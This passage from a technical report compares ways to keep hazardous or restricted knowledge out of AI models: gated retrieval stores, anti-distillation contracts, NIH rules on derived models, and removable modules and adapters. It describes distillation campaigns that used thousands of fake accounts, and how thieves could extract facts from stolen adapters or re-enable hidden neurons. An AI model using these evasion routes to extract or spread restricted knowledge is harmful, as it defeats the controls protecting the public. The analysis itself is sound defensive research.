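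The provider would mark a session as soon as the store returns a restricted document. It would have to put the same mark on everything made from that session, including summaries, users' ratings of answers, examples that engineers save for testing, and lessons like those Dong and colleagues extracted from records of play. The provider would lose some valuable training data, since sessions with expert users are probably among the most instructive it has.

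Microsoft makes a related promise that it doesn't use one organisation's Copilot Tuning data to train general models for others. Customers mostly have to trust such a promise, because they can't see what goes into the next model. A provider with a gated store could offer some evidence by planting an invented number in a restricted document, as in the test for leaks through distillation. Cleared testers would then ask about the number in ordinary sessions. If the next general model can give the number without retrieval, the provider has failed to keep the restricted data out of training. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the exclusion worked.

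### Contracts against distillation

Outside customers have their own copies of the answers, so the provider's policy on its own training doesn't affect them. Providers usually restrict these customers by contract. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to train an AI model on its models' outputs without permission and explicitly mention distillation. Separate commercial terms forbid using the service to build competing products or train competing models.

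Such terms are hard to enforce. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to make much difference.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, data about the requests and reports from other companies. It responded by improving detection and tightening checks on account types it considered high-risk, including education and research accounts. These measures may prevent later campaigns, but they can't undo the 16 million exchanges that had already taken place.

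OpenAI has had similar trouble. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began no later than the first week of July. In February, the company had warned a US House of Representatives committee about third-party routing services and unauthorised resellers, according to a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A company that trains a student model using access from a reseller may never have signed the provider's terms.

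Enforcement can also penalize innocent customers. Cornelißen describes an anonymous post from November 2026 which said that Anthropic had accused the poster's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove its innocence. The poster said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated tests had triggered the accusation. The story is unconfirmed, and Anthropic hadn't commented when Cornelißen wrote about it. But the explanation is plausible, since automated tests and distillation can both involve sending many systematic questions. Literature reviews can too, so a mistaken suspension could cut off a cleared laboratory in the middle of its work.

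A gated store should be easier to protect by contract than a public chatbot. It has far fewer users, and the operator has already checked who they are, so the operator can make their employers sign too. Creating thousands of fake accounts would be difficult if each one needed a biosafety certificate. But somebody who wants a few critical details needs only a handful of answers, and a system that looks for unusual volumes of traffic probably won't notice them. The contract also binds only those who signed it. If Ana breaks it and gives her file to a stranger, the provider may be able to sue her, but it has no agreement with the stranger.

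### Data-access rules that cover trained models

Researchers who use sensitive data often sign an agreement about what they may do with it, and such an agreement can extend to models. The clearest example comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which gives approved researchers access to human genetic data. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a generative model that they develop with the restricted data counts as a "data derivative", and so do its weights. The existing restrictions on derivatives therefore apply:

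- Researchers may develop such a model only if NIH has approved that use.
- They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users.
- They may not keep it after the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project.

The second of these is close to Bhatt and colleagues' rule, but it relies on a legal agreement instead of software. The third adds a form of revocation, since permission to hold the model expires with permission to hold the data. NIH also treats typing restricted data into a public AI tool as a breach of the agreement. A gated store with similar terms would have to run its model where the operator controls the inputs, or get explicit permission to send documents to an outside provider.

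NIH describes these restrictions as interim, until it issues further guidance. In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ways to reduce leaks from shared models without holding back innovation. That December, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on access to data from human research participants.

These rules are meant to protect the privacy of people who gave genetic samples, but the same structure would suit hazardous knowledge. The operator of a gated store could define every derived model as restricted material and require the same clearance for it as for the documents. The definition should explicitly include models trained on answers. NIH's notice covers models developed with the data but doesn't mention student models trained on those models' outputs, so a customer could argue that such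 a student wasn't developed with the data.

This agreement binds the outside customer, which the permission rule alone can't do. It also gives the operator some leverage, because a laboratory that breaks it could lose access to data it needs for other work. But the operator has to find out about the breach first. A laboratory can certify that it has deleted a model, and an inspector can check the computers the laboratory declares, but neither can prove that no copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

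## Removable modules in the weights as an alternative

A gated store has its three properties because the operator can withhold one piece of knowledge without changing the rest. The operator can't do this with an ordinary model's weights. But a developer could train a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a part that software can switch off, and then the provider might not need an external store.

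### One module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a four-step method that Roland and others at AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

1. Before training, the developer adds extra neurons to every layer of the model. They form small groups, called modules, with one for each dual-use category.
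2. On general text, the model learns in the usual way. Now and then the software also switches on a random module, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.
3. On virology text, the general weights and the virology module make predictions together. Training always updates the module, but freezes the general weights some or all of the time.
4. At deployment, the provider keeps the virology module for cleared users and deletes it or switches it off for everyone else.

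The output of each expanded layer is

output = G(h) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h)

where h is the layer's input, G is the general part, Eᵢ is module i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

Anthropic's summary of the method describes the general weights as frozen on dual-use text, but in the main experiment, training froze them for only about half of that text. This is a compromise between preserving general ability and removing the targeted knowledge, as a smaller experiment on children's stories shows. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text equally well, so a score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. When they never froze the general weights instead of always freezing them, the score on general stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97, but the score on topics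 whose modules they had removed also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The virology text consisted of published papers, so it is at most a proxy for hazardous knowledge. GRAM performed similarly to five separately filtered models, on both the subjects it kept and those it removed, and used a fifth of the training computation. Switching on all four modules together did not make the model worse at virology.

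They then retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, while a standard unlearning method mostly failed. In the children's stories, retraining raised the score on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 with unlearning. The scores start high because predicting a children's story mostly takes general English. The test was mild compared with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who retrained their filtered models on roughly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect that retraining on more data would restore some of the lost ability.

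GRAM may have an advantage over filtering when the developer can't label all the hazardous text. With half the labels missing, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). This is probably because once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. But the missing labels were chosen at random, whereas a developer is more likely to miss documents that are hard to recognise, and the knowledge in those might not end up in the right module.

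The results held at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. As with filtering, the gap widened with size. However, Roland and colleagues add in a post about the work that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer a virologist's questions. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

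### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM has to be part of training from the start, so it doesn't help a developer whose model already contains the knowledge. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues introduced REX in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. REX works on finished models with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on.

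1. In each layer, the developer finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most, compared with general text. The developer copies them and weakens the originals.
2. The model trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and the router learns to send such text to them. General text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off, so the hazardous knowledge left in the originals gradually fades.
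3. The developer cuts out the copies and cleans up the rest with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on unwanted topics.
4. For any later training, the developer puts the copies back, trains the whole model, and cuts them out again before release.

Jin and colleagues used the WMDP papers as their hazardous text, so these results are for proxy knowledge. The table gives scores on the original WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, excluding the life-science parts.

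| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies cut out, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies cut out, then RMU (REX) | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the copies attached, then cut again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

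Putting the copies back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they clearly hold much of the knowledge. But a good deal also remains outside them. Cutting out the copies lowered Qwen's score only to 62.9%, and RMU lowered it the rest of the way. Fine-tuning without the copies then brought the score back to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before RMU. The same happened with Intern-S2. The fine-tuning data left out the life sciences, so the models probably didn't learn the answers from it. More likely, RMU had hidden knowledge that was still in the weights.

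The main result, a rise from 32.4% to only 42.8%, therefore applies to a provider that does its own fine-tuning and keeps the copies. Somebody who downloads the public version won't have the copies to put back, so 63.0% is a better guide to what ordinary fine-tuning would recover, though that is still much better than RMU alone.

REX also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by about five points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss across the three models. The method had trouble separating hazardous biology from related subjects, as one would expect if the two are entangled.

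Another model from October 2026, *Safin-1.5* (2026), uses REX with a single set of removable experts for both biology and computer security. This makes the model simpler, but a provider can't give a virologist access to the biology knowledge without also giving access to the computer security knowledge.

### Separate neurons for each article

A module for all of virology doesn't help if the tile company wants to delete only document C. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (June 2026) showed how to make the removable parts much smaller in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source.

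Each layer has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. A random-number generator seeded with an article's title picks 100 neurons from the pool, and these are active whenever the model trains on that article. Two articles have 1.25 of these neurons in common on average (100 × 100 / 8,000). A fact that appears in only one article tends to end up in that article's neurons, because training on other articles disturbs them less than it disturbs the always-on neurons. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the always-on neurons.

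When the researchers switched off an article's neurons, the model mostly lost the facts found only in that article but kept facts that other articles also stated. The resulting model closely matched one retrained without the article. They also trained a model on web pages and the Harry Potter books, with one set of neurons for the books. After they switched that set off, the model relearned the books no faster than one that had never seen them. Fine-tuning, by contrast, reversed ordinary unlearning within ten steps. Neither experiment involved hazardous material.

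This has nearly the same effect as deleting a document from a store, including the limitation that a fact stated elsewhere survives. But the developer has to decide what counts as a source before training, and Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested how later training affects the separation.

Switching off an article's neurons also leaves its facts in the weights. Anyone who steals the model and knows how it picks neurons can use the article's title to switch them back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer could erase an article permanently by setting its neurons' weights to zero, but other articles use those neurons too. With 6 million articles, each neuron in the pool belongs to about 75,000 articles. Erasing one article would remove about 1.25% of every other article's neurons, and erasing 80 would zero about 63% of the pool. Permanent erasure therefore seems practical only for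 a few sources, or with a much larger pool.

The model also needs an input specifying which article's neurons to use. In the Wikipedia tests, the researchers supplied the right article. A real service would have to search for it, and could check permissions and keep a log at that point. It would then have many of the same components as a gated store.

### An adapter for each document

Another option is to give each document its own adapter, which the company could delete or restrict much as it would the document. A model is less accurate with an adapter than with the document in its input. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on patient records, research papers, stories, company reports and technical support notes. Qwen3-8B scored 24.9 on average without the document, 64.5 with the most common kind of adapter, and 73.6 with the document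 in its input. With Cartridges, the small trained caches described earlier, it scored 70.6.

Questions that need several documents are harder. When Rakotonirina and colleagues merged the adapters of three retrieved documents instead of using one, accuracy on the company reports fell from 34.5 to 4.9. Cartridges worked much better with several documents, and their score on the patient records rose from 70.8 with one retrieved document to 83.2 with ten. However, cartridges made the model worse at other tasks, particularly programming. For a laboratory store, where the answer may be spread over several papers, cartridges look like the better choice.

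In *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who steals an adapter can recover the document from it. They tested this because they want users to be able to send adapters to a cloud service instead of private documents. They trained a network on almost 30,000 pairs of documents and adapters, then had it reconstruct 100 other documents from their adapters alone. It recovered at most 9% of the pairs of neighbouring words, and even one of the best reconstructions had the wrong dates, names and titles.

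This gives some protection to the exact text of a document but very little to a fact in it, such as the kiln setting. A thief who also has the main model can attach document C's adapter and ask for the setting, as Charakorn and colleagues did with their hidden number, without reconstructing the document. Liu and colleagues list such adapters among the things an attacker might turn back into text. Their warning about weak inversion models applies here too, because Chen and colleagues tested their network only on their own adapters. A thief who didn't know what to ask could still find out what an adapter is about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject changes a model's internal signals in ways that reveal the subject.

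### Stores and modules compared

| | Gated store | Module for each subject (GRAM, REX) | Separate part for each document (article neurons, adapters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one document | The operator deletes it and whatever the store derived from it. | No part holds only that document. The provider has to retrain the module or give up the whole subject. | The provider switches off the article's neurons or deletes the adapter. |
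| User tiers | Any combination of documents | 2ⁿ combinations of n subjects | Any combination in principle, but merging adapters can ruin accuracy |
| Log | Which documents the model received | Which subjects were on | Which articles or adapters were on |
| Theft of the model's weights | The thief gets nothing from the store, unless they steal that too. | The thief gets the subject if its module is in the stolen files. | Article neurons go with the model. Adapters can be in separate files. |
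| Depth of expertise | Whatever the model can work out from the passages | Facts and skills from training on the whole subject | Mostly the contents of single documents |
| Running cost | A search and a longer input for every question | Little extra per question, but new knowledge requires more training | Shorter inputs, but adapters take time to make and space to store |

The clearest advantage of modules over retrieval stores is depth, because training on a whole field can give a model skills as well as facts. GRAM's prediction scores are consistent with this, but they don't measure how useful the model would be to an expert.

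The store is better for anything that changes often or needs precise control. A new paper is available as soon as the operator adds it, and each of thousands of documents can have its own permission list, so Ana and Ben can have access to different documents within one subject. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with far fewer categories, using four subjects in the main experiment and up to 20 topics in an experiment with children's stories. With more topics, the model kept its general performance, but removing a topic became slightly less effective.

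Whether adapters use less memory and time than retrieval depends on the length of the documents. Charakorn and colleagues' model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to read a 128,000-token text, but less than 50 megabytes when it used an adapter instead. For short passages the saving may disappear. Chen and colleagues' system, which generates a new adapter for each question, took 0.81 seconds on average with an 8-billion-weight model, compared with 0.52 seconds for ordinary retrieval. Making the adapters in advance avoids that delay, but storing one for every document takes a lot of space (*Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, 2025).

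A provider could combine the two approaches by putting general virology in a module and keeping the most sensitive details in a gated store. A cleared user would then get a model with general knowledge of the field that can also look up the documents that user is allowed to read. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that earlier studies found knowledge in adapters and knowledge in the input to be largely complementary, which is weak evidence for combining them. The provider would have to protect both the module and the store, but a leak of one would not expose everything.

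*Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a problem that both approaches share. If a model can keep learning after release, or work out missing knowledge from what it already knows, leaving that knowledge out gives only temporary protection. A model couldn't work out a secret like 7294 by reasoning alone, because nothing else implies it, but it might work out a laboratory method that follows from general biology.

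### Students have no module to remove

Suppose the tile company trains a module on A, B and C and switches it on only for Ana. She asks for the kiln setting, saves the answer and trains a student on her file. In the notation used for context distillation, the student now learns to minimise

KL( p(y | x, module on) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

Distillation has the same result when the teacher's knowledge is in a removable module instead of a document. The number 7294 ends up in the student's ordinary weights, so no module can be switched off to remove it. Switching off the teacher's module stops Ana from getting more answers but doesn't change the student.

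Modules make it harder to decide which answers are safe to train on. With a store, the log can record that C was in the teacher's input for 20 of Ana's 200 answers, but with a module it records only that the subject's module was switched on, so any of the 200 might draw on C. Under the rule for derived models, a student trained on any of them could serve only people cleared for everything in the module.

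A provider training its own student has two reasonable options. It can generate the training answers with the teacher's module off and start the student from fresh weights, which should produce a student without knowledge of the subject, much as Lee and colleagues' students lacked Korean. Or it can give the student its own virology module and use GRAM again, routing to that module every answer the teacher wrote with its virology module on. The log would identify those answers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the student's general weights could still pick up some virology if they also learn from those answers.

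An outside customer can simply train an ordinary model on the answers, and the provider has no switch for it.
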